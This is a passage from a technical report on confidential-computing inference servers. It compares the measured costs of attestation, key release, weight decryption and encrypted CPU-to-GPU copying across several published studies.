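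Yang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier reports of 60 to 110 milliseconds, and attribute the improvement to avoiding a queue at the host's quote generation service. Such a queue shouldn't delay GPU servers much, since even eight guests on one host would need only 56 milliseconds in total for their quotes, at 7 milliseconds each.

The host can make a far larger difference. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on proving that a CVM runs in a particular data centre, timed 500 TDX attestations on each of two machines. Each attestation took about 0.05 seconds on a Google Cloud CVM and about 1.1 seconds on a bare-metal server. The paper suggests that caching or other differences in host configuration caused the gap, but it did not test either explanation. It also timed quotes from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that some attestation schemes use as a further source of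 evidence. Each quote took about 0.3 seconds with a virtual TPM and about 0.55 seconds with a physical one.

*EnclaveX* included a GPU. Its timer started when the CVM began to collect evidence and stopped when the result came back from Trustee, the open-source verifier. With TDX and an H200, this took 1.161 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.031. The small deviation shows that the test was repeatable, but the conditions were favourable:

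- The verifier ran on the same host as the CVM, so the evidence never crossed a network.
- The host had already stored Intel's certificates.
- The testers skipped one check of the CPU quote, because Intel's library could not verify quotes from their pre-production processor.
- They also skipped those H200 measurements that Trustee did not recognise.

The missing CPU check probably made little difference to the measured time, since Misono and colleagues verified a TDX quote in 0.24 milliseconds. The missing network matters more because, as *EnclaveX* explains, a verifier contacts NVIDIA for revocation status and reference lists. *EnclaveX* doesn't specify whether the verifier did so during the timed runs.

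Without a breakdown by stage, the GPU's share of the 1.161 seconds on the *EnclaveX* machine is unknown. A CPU quote can take only a few milliseconds, in which case the GPU accounts for almost all of that time. But the bare-metal server in *Proof of Cloud* needed about 1.1 seconds without any GPU, and if the *EnclaveX* machine had the same slow path, its GPU added very little. An operator who wants to shorten attestation should time the CPU and GPU parts separately.

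The test in *OpenPcc* comes closest to what a production server using cloud verifiers would do. Its inference node, a TDX guest with an H100, runs Intel's command-line client, which collects the TDX and GPU evidence and waits for Intel and NVIDIA to respond. This took 2,032 milliseconds warm, based on 100 attestations, and 3,305 milliseconds cold. The paper does not define "warm" or "cold", but the extra 1.27 seconds plausibly come from loading software, opening network connections and fetching data that later attestations can reuse. A newly booted CVM has to do the same work, so the cold figure is the better guide to startup.

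Some of the time may also come from launching the client program, which *OpenPcc* does for every attestation, so a server that kept the client running might be faster. The distance to Intel's and NVIDIA's services, which the paper doesn't report, also affects the result.

| Test | Evidence | Verifier | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misono and colleagues, TDX | CPU | Local | 3.7 ms |
| Misono and colleagues, SEV-SNP | CPU | Local | 9.9 ms |
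| Yang and colleagues | CPU and container identity | Not included | 24 ms |
| *Proof of Cloud*, Google Cloud | CPU | Not specified | 50 ms |
| *Proof of Cloud*, bare metal | CPU | Not specified | 1,100 ms |
| *EnclaveX* | CPU and GPU | Same host, some checks skipped | 1,161 ms |
| *OpenPcc*, warm | CPU and GPU | Intel's and NVIDIA's cloud services | 2,032 ms |
| *OpenPcc*, cold | CPU and GPU | Intel's and NVIDIA's cloud services | 3,305 ms |

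An operator estimating startup time can reasonably allow 1.2 seconds for attestation and key release with a nearby verifier, or 3.3 seconds when relying on cloud services, though each figure comes from a single machine. The 3.3 seconds would add about 4% to the ordinary cold start of 74.3 seconds, and about 21% to the 16.0 seconds that CAIRN achieved for the same model.

A server may be able to hide the full 3.3-second delay by attesting while the engine's process starts, which took 7.5 seconds in Kim and colleagues' cold start. The two could overlap because the server spends much of a remote attestation waiting for replies, which leaves the processor mostly free. This could work as long as none of the imported libraries tried to use the GPU.

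### Reusing a token

*OpenPcc* reuses attestation results because attesting for every request would add a lot of latency. A gateway between the users and the inference nodes stores each node's most recent attestation token. A user's client downloads the token, checks Intel's signature, compares the contents with its own policy and confirms that the node's public key matches the one in the evidence. These checks take a median of 1.53 milliseconds. The client then encrypts prompts to that node until the token expires.

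If the gateway refreshes the token once every *N* requests, the average cost of attestation per request is:

2,032/*N* + 1.53 milliseconds

The formula gives 2,033.5 milliseconds for *N* = 1, 21.9 milliseconds for *N* = 100 and 3.6 milliseconds for *N* = 1,000. It slightly overstates the time for returning users, because a client repeats its checks only when the token changes.

The value of *N* depends on traffic and on the token's lifetime. *OpenPcc* reports a speed of 88 text tokens per second in a single stream, so a 128-token answer took about 1.45 seconds. A node running continuously would complete about 206 of these answers in five minutes, with attestation time averaging 11.4 milliseconds per answer. The paper gives a figure of under 11 milliseconds. Serving several users at once would raise *N* and further reduce the attestation time per answer.

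These averages understate the delay for a service that scales to zero. If an instance starts for one request and then stops, *N* is 1, and that request incurs the full 3.3 seconds of a cold attestation. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the delay is spread among users. In *OpenPcc*, the first request after a token expires triggers a new attestation, so one user waits two seconds and the others hardly wait at all. A gateway could avoid this by renewing each token shortly before it expires.

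A token describes the machine as it was when it produced the evidence, so a longer lifetime makes the token less fresh. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate a minute later, or Intel publishes a serious flaw in the processor, a client will keep trusting the machine until the token expires. Intel's sample token and the tokens that *OpenPcc* receives last 300 seconds, which limits the exposure to five minutes. Extending the lifetime to an hour would cut the average time added per request, at the same traffic, from 11.4 to about 2.4 milliseconds. Few users would notice a saving of 9 milliseconds, so a busy service has little reason to accept twelve times the exposure.

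*OpenPcc* also limits the risk by tying each token to a public key whose private half never leaves the CVM, so a thief who copied the token could not decrypt anything with it. A restarted CVM generates a new key and needs a new token. But none of this helps if the running machine becomes untrustworthy. In Targon, the computing network described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), validators periodically collect new evidence from each machine because a single attestation at boot could become stale.

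Fresh attestation evidence matters mainly when the owner releases the key to the weights, because the owner can refuse to send a key to a suspect machine but can't take back one it already has. It therefore makes sense to require new evidence before each release, even if users' clients accept attestation tokens that are a few minutes old.

### How the key reaches the server

Model owners normally protect large files with envelope encryption. They encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a second key that stays inside a key service. The encrypted data key can be stored next to the weights because it's useless without the second key. At startup, the server needs to receive only the data key, which is a few dozen bytes long, so the time to release it should not depend on the size of the model.

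The broker must also make sure that the key goes to the machine it has just checked. Otherwise a dishonest host could forward a genuine CVM's evidence together with a public key of its own, and receive the data key in a form that it could open. The usual defence works as follows:

1. The CVM generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. It puts a hash of the public key into the evidence. A TDX quote has a 64-byte field for data of the CVM's choosing, and the CPU's signature covers it.
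3. The broker checks the evidence and confirms that the hash matches the public key it has received.
4. The broker encrypts the data key with that public key, and only the CVM can decrypt the result.

*OpenPcc* uses the same field to protect prompts. It hashes the verifier's nonce together with the public key, so each quote is fresh and tied to one node. Targon uses the field to tie the GPU to the CPU. The CVM has its GPUs attested first and then includes the result in the TDX quote, so one signature covers both. The CVM therefore cannot collect the two pieces of evidence in parallel, but the delay is small when a quote takes only a few milliseconds.

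A CVM can attest to the broker in two ways. In the first, the CVM gets a token from the verifier and presents it to the broker. The server can use one token for several keys, and the broker only has to check a signature. In the second, the CVM sends its raw evidence to the broker, which consults a verifier. This gives the broker the newest possible result, but every key release has to wait for a full verification. Attestation and key release are then a single exchange, so listing them separately in a startup budget can count the verification twice.

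Targon's key broker forwards each TDX quote to Intel Trust Authority. With Trustee, an operator can run the verifier and the broker together, which avoids a network call.

For Azure, engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are standardising a token that suits the first route. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines one token covering the CPU, the CVM's boot process and all its GPUs, together with a temporary public key for delivering secrets. The owner should send secrets only if the verifier has found every component trustworthy and bound to the others. The draft also assumes that the hardware doesn't change after deployment and that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. A model spread over several GPUs normally does share data over such links, so the basic scenario doesn't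 cover the largest models.

General cloud key services may need extra software to check GPU evidence. A feature request to NVIDIA, *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, says that the key services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can't check the contents of NVIDIA's tokens directly. Amazon's can already make key release conditional on the measurements of a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's isolated environment. For NVIDIA GPUs, the requester would have to run a small broker between NVIDIA and the key service, which adds a step to startup and another part that can fail. The requester claims to be new to GPUs, so the request is better evidence of a practical difficulty than of what the three services can do.

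Some model owners don't want to trust the broker either. In *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, the customer can keep the secret on its own server. The cluster's broker checks the request and passes it on with the attestation report. The customer's server verifies the report again, encrypts the secret so that only the requesting workload can read it, and sends it back through the broker. The customer can refuse any individual release, but no new instance can start while the customer's server is down.

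Autoscaling also depends on what the key is tied to. *Dstack* (2025) derives an application's keys from its code and configuration, not from the machine, so the application can still read its encrypted data after moving to another host. Several servers, each inside its own TEE, hold shares of the root key, and a set number of them must cooperate to use it. *C8s* also ties secrets to the workload's measurements rather than to the node. In the system by Yang and colleagues, each storage key belongs to one workload on one node. This limits the damage if a node is compromised, but a new instance on a different node couldn't read weights stored under the old node's key. A service that scales across many hosts therefore needs portable keys or a separate encrypted copy of the weights for each host.

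No experiment in the table above includes the release of a model key. *OpenPcc* served a freely downloadable Llama model. *EnclaveX* also timed a check of the application itself, which took 0.015 seconds on average, but it installed the signing key for that check by hand instead of fetching it from Trustee. The 0.015-second figure is rough, because the standard deviation was ten times the average.

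The cryptography is fast. *OpenPcc* reports 0.378 milliseconds to agree on a shared secret, 0.007 to derive a key from it, and at most about 0.011 to encrypt 64 kilobytes. The rest of a release consists of a policy check and one or two network round trips. If the token has already been obtained and the broker is in the same region, a reasonable guess for the total is tens of milliseconds. The key service's hardware could add to this. NVIDIA's reference design requires a hardware-backed vault for the keys, and such devices can perform only a limited number of operations per second. An operator should time the vault under load before assuming that key release adds no delay.

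### When many instances start at once

Rate limits may well delay attestation when a few hundred servers start together, for instance after a power failure or a sudden rise in traffic, though they rarely affect a single server. Intel (2025) allows 1,000 requests per five minutes to Trust Authority's API and may reject any beyond that. If each attestation uses one request for the nonce and one for the evidence, the limit is 500 attestations per five minutes. When 1,000 servers start at once, half of them could wait up to five minutes, which is far longer than any attestation in the experiments and longer than the rest of the cold start.

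Requests from servers that are already running count toward the same limit. In Intel's sample, tokens last five minutes, the same as the limit's period. A fleet of 400 servers that renewed each token as it expired would use 800 requests per period, leaving enough for 100 new instances. Intel doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each customer or to each access key. A large operator should find out and test a mass restart in advance.

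Chaining Intel's and NVIDIA's services also makes startup depend on both. Intel warns that if NRAS is slow or unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error and no token. A long delay can cause the nonce to expire, forcing the CVM to start again. Intel recommends that client software retry, but retries from hundreds of servers count towards the rate limit, so the software should space them out at random intervals. If each service were available 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, both would be available 99.8% of the time, and no new server could attest for about 17 hours a year.

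NVIDIA also announced that NRAS, OCSP and the RIM service would require access keys from 15 August 2025, with rate limits for requests that lack one, but the notice gives no figure for those limits. Intel's June 2026 documentation still describes the key as optional but strongly recommends it for production, because requests without one may be throttled and have no guarantee of service. A free key may not be enough, because NVIDIA's terms for the research tier (NVIDIA, 2025) forbid production use and exclude the service from its service-level agreement.

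Running the verifier locally removes only part of the dependency on remote services. In NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the customer's machine compares the measurements but still contacts NVIDIA for reference lists (RIM) and certificate status (OCSP). Intel offers a similar option for Trust Authority, with the same restriction. A local verifier keeps working if only NRAS fails, but it stops if the RIM or OCSP service fails, unless it has already stored the data. NVIDIA's document on the fully remote method is titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, so an operator may have to justify the local method to its customers.

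The feature request describes the same problem from the user's side. It warns that calling NRAS at every container start would cause delays at scale and make each start depend on NVIDIA's availability. It overstates the problem by saying the call is required, since it also mentions the local verifier. Its point about caching is fair, though, because the writer found no documented rule for how long to keep reference lists and revocation data or for who should control the cache.

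A verifier can safely keep the reference list for a given driver or firmware version for a long time, because NVIDIA signs it. Certificate status can change suddenly, so a week-old answer could miss a GPU that NVIDIA revoked yesterday. Caching certificate status can also conflict with a strict policy. Intel's sample token records whether each OCSP reply contained the verifier's nonce, and a stored reply to an earlier request won't contain the new one. If the owner requires a match, the verifier has to call NVIDIA at every attestation.

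The model owner, or someone it trusts, should run the cache or at least set the maximum age of its entries, because the cloud operator might benefit from serving old data. If the operator ran the cache, a revoked GPU could appear valid until the stored reply expired. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product of this kind called Trust Outpost. It is an on-premises verifier that caches both kinds of data and is meant for very large deployments and sites without an internet connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

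During an outage, servers that already have their keys can keep the model in memory and continue to answer any client whose token is still valid. Warm instances therefore protect against a failed verifier as well as slow starts. Periodic attestation can undo this protection. Targon marks a machine as offline as soon as any verification step fails. If its software treats a timeout as a failure, an outage at Intel or NVIDIA could take healthy machines out of service. An operator that re-attests running servers should allow a short grace period if the verifier doesn't respond, but not if it returns a negative result.

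## Benchmarks of decrypting stored weights

Once the CVM has its data key, it can decrypt the weights, which the model owner encrypted before giving them to the operator. In the most detailed published benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model took 25 seconds longer to load from an encrypted file than from an unencrypted one. Decryption itself is fast on a modern processor, and most of the delay came from the software repeatedly copying the data within memory.

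### Encryption at rest and on the link

The owner encrypts the weight file and controls the key through a key broker. This encryption at rest protects the weights wherever they are stored. The link between the CVM and the GPU is encrypted separately, with session keys.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how a proprietary model is decrypted from storage and then encrypted again for transfer to the GPU. Each byte goes through three cryptographic operations: the confidential virtual machine (CVM) decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the link, and the GPU decrypts it. The CVM can't forward the original encrypted file because the GPU's session keys didn't exist when the owner encrypted it.

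### Published weights need a hash but no key

Users of an openly published model still need to know that the host hasn't altered the weights or swapped in another model. *SNPGuard* (Wilke and Scopelliti, 2024), a set of open-source tools for booting and attesting AMD CVMs, uses a Linux feature called dm-verity for this kind of check. dm-verity hashes each block of a disk and combines the hashes into a tree with a single root hash. The root hash goes into the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. The kernel checks each block whenever a program reads it and stops the machine if the block doesn't match.

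The root hash can be public, so the CVM boots without waiting for a key and can attest at any later time. dm-verity makes the disk read-only, which is fine for weights. Hashing takes processor time, and SHA-256, a common choice, is often slower than AES decryption on the same core. Leaving out encryption therefore avoids the key exchange but may not save much computation. Wilke and Scopelliti suggest that dm-verity might read faster than an encrypted disk with integrity protection, but they did not time either one.

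### Where decryption can happen

Where weights are decrypted affects memory mapping and lazy loading, two features that model loaders rely on. Memory mapping lets a program treat a file as if it were already in memory, while the operating system reads each part when the program accesses it. With lazy loading, the program reads a short index and then fetches only the tensors it needs (arrays of numbers, here usually one weight matrix each). According to NVIDIA, the loader for Safetensors, a popular format for model files, creates an empty tensor on the GPU and fills it from the memory-mapped file with little copying in between.

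| What the owner encrypts | Can reading, decrypting and copying to the GPU overlap? | Lazy loading and memory mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Whole disk | Yes, block by block | Both work, since the engine sees an ordinary file |
| Container image | Reading and decrypting can; copying usually waits for the unpacked image | Both work after unpacking |
| Whole file | Reading and decrypting can, if the owner encrypted in chunks; copying usually waits | Neither works until the CVM has a decrypted copy |
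| Each tensor | Yes, tensor by tensor | Lazy loading works; a mapped file holds only ciphertext, so each tensor needs a decrypted buffer |

Whole-disk encryption requires the fewest changes to the engine, because the kernel decrypts each block before passing it to the program. In Wilke and Scopelliti's version, which uses the Linux tool dm-crypt, the encrypted disk also holds the operating system, so boot pauses until the owner has checked the attestation and sent the key. An operator could avoid this pause by putting the weights on a separate encrypted disk and unlocking it after boot. There seem to be no published timings of model loading from a dm-crypt disk. The nearest evidence is the earlier boot test with an encrypted CVM image, which didn't involve a model.

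Red Hat and the confidential computing company Tinfoil are exploring encrypted container images, which fit existing tools for distributing software. In their design, the CVM pulls the image only after attestation succeeds. Since the image is useless without its key, an operator could probably download it to the host earlier so that the transfer doesn't add to startup time. But container software normally unpacks the whole image before the container starts, so the first layer of the model can't go to the GPU while the last is still arriving. Red Hat gives no timings for this design.

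Encrypting a whole model file hides its index as well as its weights. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) argues that the loader must then decrypt the entire file before it can use any of it. This is true of current loaders, but reading and decryption can overlap. Concryptor, a file-encryption tool, splits files into chunks and encrypts one batch on all processor cores while it reads the next and writes the previous one. A decryption program could work the same way.

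The benefit of overlapping is easy to estimate. Let *W* be the size of the weights and *r*, *d* and *c* the rates of reading, decrypting and copying to the GPU. One after another, the steps take:

*W*/*r* + *W*/*d* + *W*/*c*

If the stages overlap perfectly, the total time approaches *W* divided by the slowest of the three rates. Kim and colleagues' cold start used a 15.2 GB model, and their disk read 4.9 GB per second. With one core decrypting at 5.6 GB per second, reading and then decrypting that model would take 5.8 seconds. Overlapping the two steps would take 3.1 seconds, the same as reading alone.

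### How a CryptoTensors file works

CryptoTensors extends Safetensors. An ordinary Safetensors file starts with a readable header that lists each tensor's name, shape, data type and position, and the rest of the file is raw data. Zhu and colleagues keep this layout and add four fields to the header:

- The key field identifies the encryption and signing keys and where to get them. The location can be a local file, a web address or a key broker.
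- The encryption field holds what the loader needs to decrypt each tensor, including the tensor's own key in encrypted form.
- The policy field contains one set of rules for the loader to check and another for the key broker.
- The signature field holds a digital signature over the rest of the header.

Each tensor has its own random key, and a master key encrypts (wraps) all of these keys, so the server needs only one key release however many tensors the model has. Encrypted tensors are exactly as long as the originals, so they stay at the same positions in the file. The scheme adds about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for the 707 tensors of Qwen3-32B.

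Loading goes as follows:

1. The loader reads the header, gets the signing key and checks the signature.
2. It checks the local rules, which may require an attestation report.
3. If the master key is with a broker, the loader sends it the header and the machine's measurements.
4. The broker checks the signature and its own rules, then returns the master key.
5. When the engine asks for a tensor, the loader unwraps that tensor's key, decrypts the data and keeps the result for later requests.

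The readable header reveals the model's architecture, which some owners want to hide. If the owner doesn't mind, an engine could save time by reading the weights' shapes from the header and starting to compile before the key arrives.

The format also lets the owner encrypt only some of the tensors, such as those changed by fine-tuning. This speeds up loading, but the signature doesn't reveal changes to the plaintext tensors, because the header holds authentication tags only for the encrypted ones. A partly encrypted model on an untrusted host would also need something like dm-verity.

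### How much of the loading time is cryptography

Zhu and colleagues loaded six Qwen3 models in vLLM and in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. The table shows loading times in seconds for four of them. The sizes are the accelerator memory that vLLM reported, converted to gigabytes.

| Model | Size | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
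| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.5 GB | 1.8 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 GB | 4.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.8 GB | 9.6 | 50.2 | 3.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.1 GB | 21.2 | 107.7 | 7.6 | 111.9 |

The paper reports an average slowdown of about eight times in vLLM, but its figures for the six models average thirteen. Encrypted weights load at roughly 0.6 GB per second, so a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take nearly four minutes.

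Encryption has a smaller effect on a full cold start. For Qwen3-8B, vLLM took another two minutes after loading to produce its first token, so encryption lengthened startup from about 124 to 150 seconds (21%).

A profile of one tensor shows where the time went. Its shape is [151936, 1024], which makes 155.6 million numbers. The paper gives its size as about 300 MiB, so each number takes two bytes, and the tensor holds 311 MB. In PyTorch, the library that both engines use, the stages were:

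| Stage | Seconds | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the encrypted data into a new buffer | 0.185 | 1.7 GB/s |
| Decrypt it | 0.055 | 5.6 GB/s |
| Turn the result into a Python object | 0.168 | 1.8 GB/s |
| Whole operation | 0.410 | 0.8 GB/s |

In a separate test, the first access to this tensor took 0.458 seconds (0.68 GB per second), compared with 0.043 seconds (7.2 GB per second) for an unencrypted Safetensors file. The loader had already decrypted the data by the second access, but this still took 0.193 seconds because the loader had to build the Python object.

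The decryption rate of 5.6 GB per second is about what a server core can do with its built-in AES instructions. *OpenPcc* reports 0.011 milliseconds to encrypt 64 kilobytes, or about 6 GB per second. Cryptography accounts for 14% of the loading time in the profile, and the way the software moves data accounts for the other 86%. For the 15.2 GB model in the 74.3-second cold start, decryption alone would take 2.7 seconds on one core, adding about 4%. The full slowdown that Zhu and colleagues saw in vLLM, scaled to that model, would add about 23 seconds, or nearly a third.

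These benchmarks have important limits for confidential servers. The models were stored on a 7,200 rpm hard disk, which normally reads a few hundred megabytes per second at best. Yet vLLM loaded the plain Qwen3-8B at 9.5 GB per second, so the file must have been in the operating system's memory cache. A newly booted CVM has an empty cache and must read the file from storage, which would lengthen both the plain and encrypted loads and reduce the ratio between them. The tests ran in ordinary containers on an unnamed accelerator, and the paper leaves the details of using a remote key broker to future work.

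The copying could well be slower inside a CVM. The two copies ran at 1.7 to 1.8 GB per second, close to the 2 GB per second that Misono and colleagues measured for ordinary VMs using fresh memory. If using fresh memory also limits the speed here, a CVM would add its extra 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per gigabyte to each copy.

The developers have since revised CryptoTensors (2026), with the latest release in March. Version 0.2 lets Python use the decrypted buffer directly, without another copy. If that removed the whole last stage from the profile, the tensor would load in 0.24 seconds instead of 0.41, but the documentation includes no timings to confirm this.

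The new version also encrypts each tensor in chunks of 2 MiB, so several cores could work on one tensor at once. Chunks could also help when a model is spread over several GPUs, each with its own process that holds a slice of every matrix. The library tested in the paper decrypts a whole tensor even when the engine requests only a slice, so eight such processes would each decrypt the same whole tensor.

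### Tensorizer

Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, is an older tool with a similar purpose. It puts a model's tensors into a single file outside the container image, and a server streams that file from network storage. According to CoreWeave's *tensorizer*, customers run models as serverless functions, and loading time is a major part of the delay when these scale up. vLLM's *Loading Models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* says the engine can load such files straight to the GPU and supports encrypted ones.

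CoreWeave reports that GPT-J, a 20 GB model, loads at about 5 GB per second over a 40-gigabit network. At that rate, which is the network's full speed, loading would take four seconds. CoreWeave's *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither page mentions encryption in connection with it, so it probably applies to an unencrypted file.

An encrypted file could be slower to load, because CoreWeave uses a modified form of XSalsa20-Poly1305, a cipher that a processor's AES instructions can't speed up. The server would probably need several cores to decrypt data as fast as the network delivers it. Anyone planning to use Tensorizer in a CVM should time an encrypted load before relying on the figure of 5 GB per second.

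### Decrypting one layer while computing another

The closest studies of overlapping decryption with inference were done on phone-class hardware. Phones have too little memory to keep a language model loaded, so each request may involve a cold start. Both prototypes described here, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, use Arm TrustZone, which divides a device into a normal world, where the operating system and apps run, and a secure world, which they can't read. Both run the model in the secure world, on the CPU and an NPU, a small AI accelerator.

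A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the loader can determine in advance which weights the engine will need next. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds three tasks before each computation: allocating memory, reading the weights and decrypting them. Its scheduler runs the most urgent task that is ready, and splits long tasks into small pieces so that decrypting a later layer can't delay the computation of an earlier one. When memory allows, the system also keeps the first few layers decrypted between requests, because the engine has nothing to compute while it waits for them.

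Loading an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B on a board with 16 GB of memory added 11.6 seconds to a request when no steps overlapped. Allocating memory took up to 4.2 seconds of this, starting the software took 2.3 seconds, and decrypting 8 GB took 0.9 seconds. Reading from flash storage took most of the rest. The overlapped pipeline cut the time to the first token by up to 40.6%, in addition to the gains from using the NPU and saving the software's initial state.

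The remaining cost of protection depends on the length of the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared their system with an unprotected one that also overlapped its loading:

| Prompt length | Extra time to first token | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 2.5–22.3% | Reading from flash |
| 128 tokens | 22.2–55.3% | CPU work, including decryption |
| 512 tokens | 10.2–15.2% | Computation on the CPU and NPU |

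With short prompts, the CPU can decrypt weights while it waits for storage, and with long prompts it can do so while it waits for the NPU. At medium prompt lengths, the CPU is the bottleneck, so decryption delays the answer.

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much decryption slows prompt processing when the two overlap. The system reads and decrypts layer *i* + 1 while it computes layer *i*. When each step ran alone, reading 8 GB took 3.27 seconds, decrypting it on four cores took 1.32 seconds, and processing a 128-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B took 2.825 seconds. When decryption ran at the same time, processing the prompt took 3.332 seconds, about 18% longer, because both needed the CPU and the same memory. The extra half second is nearly two-fifths of the time decryption takes alone, so the overlap hid only about three-fifths of the decryption time.

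Some phones have a circuit that decrypts data on its way from storage, which would avoid this competition. Wu and colleagues' board didn't have one, so they emulated the effect and estimated that it would shorten the time to the first token by another 16% on average.

### From phones to data-centre GPUs

A server's engine also uses the layers in a known order, so a confidential loader could read, decrypt and copy different layers at the same time. In the phone results, as in the CryptoTensors profile, decryption is a small part of the work. Allocating protected memory by the standard method took several times as long as decrypting the weights in both prototypes. The equivalent on a server is the time a CVM spends accepting new memory.

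The idea of hiding decryption behind the first prompt doesn't carry over to an H100. A 128-token prompt for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about two trillion calculations, which occupied the phone-class board for nearly three seconds. An H100 can do roughly a thousand trillion per second at 16-bit precision, so it would finish in milliseconds. It would be better to overlap decryption with the 24.4 seconds of compilation in the ordinary cold start, provided the engine can compile before its weights arrive. Compilation also runs on the CPU, so the two would compete for it. If this interference added back two-fifths of the decryption time, as it did in FlexServe, 2.7 seconds of overlapped decryption would still add about one second to startup. A server with 26 virtual processors per GPU should lose less than that.

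The phone timings don't include copying weights to a separate accelerator memory. A phone's NPU shares physical memory with the CPU, so it can use the weights as soon as the CPU has decrypted them, whereas a data-centre GPU has its own memory and must receive each layer over the encrypted link. The timings also exclude any wait for a remote key broker, because Wang and colleagues keep the model's key on the device, encrypted under a hardware key.

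Wang and colleagues say their phone system may be inefficient for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, because it loads all the experts whether or not the prompt needs them. This matters less on a data-centre server, which normally keeps every expert in GPU memory anyway because different users' requests will soon need most of them.

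## Microbenchmarks and loader experiments on moving weights to the GPU

After decrypting the stored weights, the CVM encrypts them again and sends them to the GPU's memory. Three groups timed such copies on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in mid-2026, and all found that confidential mode cuts the speed from more than 50 GB per second to about 11 or less. At 11 GB per second, the 15.2 GB model in the ordinary cold start would take 1.4 seconds to copy instead of 0.3. Yet in the most detailed loading experiment on confidential GPUs, a 63 GB model took nearly five minutes to load with default software, and the copy explains only a few seconds of that.

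### The path of one block of weights

Gu and colleagues worked out much of the path on an H100 by intercepting the CUDA driver's calls to OpenSSL, a cryptography library. Asad and Grunseid traced the same library on a B200. Their findings give this sequence:

1. The model loader calls a CUDA copy function and gives it the address of a block of weights in the CVM's protected memory.
2. The CUDA driver divides the block into pieces. In Asad and Grunseid's trace, which recorded copies in the opposite direction, each piece was about 517 KB.
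3. A CPU core encrypts each piece with a session key, adds a tag that reveals any tampering, and puts the result in the bounce buffer.
4. A copy engine, one of the GPU's circuits for moving data, fetches the encrypted piece over PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU.
5. The copy engine decrypts the piece with its own AES hardware, checks the tag and writes the plaintext to the protected region of GPU memory.

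The CUDA driver is closed source, so Gu and colleagues inferred parts of this sequence from the keys the driver requested. An H100 has 44 session keys, and 32 of them belong to its eight logical copy engines, with four keys each. Programs reach a copy engine through channels, and each channel keeps a counter so that every piece of data is encrypted differently. If a dishonest host resends an old piece, the counter no longer matches and the GPU rejects it.

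The GPU's bounce buffer is separate from the one that Linux uses for virtual disks and network cards. Asad and Grunseid monitored the Linux buffer and saw only disk and network traffic, although *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) gives it as an example of what the GPU path uses. Weights that a CVM reads from a virtual disk therefore pass through both buffers, first Linux's and then the GPU's.

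### Why GPU computation barely slows down

Confidential mode protects GPU memory with a firewall instead of encrypting it, so once the weights arrive, the GPU reads them as plaintext without extra work. On a B300, Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. A memory-access test ran at 91% of normal speed, and they don't explain this larger drop.

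Confidential mode slows instructions to the GPU, because they also cross the protected link. Asad and Grunseid found that launching one GPU program took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 in ordinary mode. One pass through their 36-layer test model needed about 181 launches. When the CPU made each launch separately, a pass took 6.4 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.6 in ordinary mode, a difference of about 3.7 before rounding. Even a thousand such warm-up passes would add only about four seconds to startup. The delay could be longer on a large server, since each launch took about 31 microseconds in a group of eight GPUs.

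Startup can also affect how fast the engine runs later. Some engines time several versions of a GPU program at startup and keep the fastest. NVIDIA advises against using CUDA's standard event timer for this in confidential mode because it is inaccurate, and Asad and Grunseid warn that it can return negative times. An engine that relies on this timer may choose a slow version and use it for as long as the instance runs. FlashInfer, a library of GPU programs for language models, now uses a different clock in confidential mode, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

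### Copy speeds in three studies

The table compares copy rates from the CPU to one GPU, in GB per second. The operating system locks pinned memory in place so that a device can read it directly. Pageable memory is ordinary memory, which the operating system may move.

| Test | GPU | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang, one context | B300 | 55.5 | 11.3 |
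| Yin and Wang, one context | RTX Pro 6000 | 56.6 | 11.5–11.7 |
| Yin and Wang, one context | H200 | 55.3 | 10.0 |
| Asad and Grunseid, large copies | B200 | Not given | About 10 |
| Asad and Grunseid, separate figure | B200 | 51.6 | 3.5 |
| Verma and Drean, pinned | B300 | 55.7 | 4–11 |
| Verma and Drean, pageable | B300 | 19.2 | 15.0 |

Three groups on different machines measured 10 to 12 GB per second for large copies, and the rate hardly changed between the older H200 and the newer Blackwell GPUs. The limit therefore probably lies in the encrypted path, and a faster GPU would not raise it.

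Each study also contains a much lower figure. In a second test program, Yin and Wang got only 4.9 to 5.0 GB per second from one context. Asad and Grunseid report 3.5 GB per second in a section on communication between GPUs, but don't reconcile it with their own figure of 10 GB per second. The low end of Verma and Drean's range is 4 GB per second. Copy size could explain much of this, since Asad and Grunseid's rate fell to 4.9 GB per second when they copied 256 KB at a time, but none of the papers tests that explanation.

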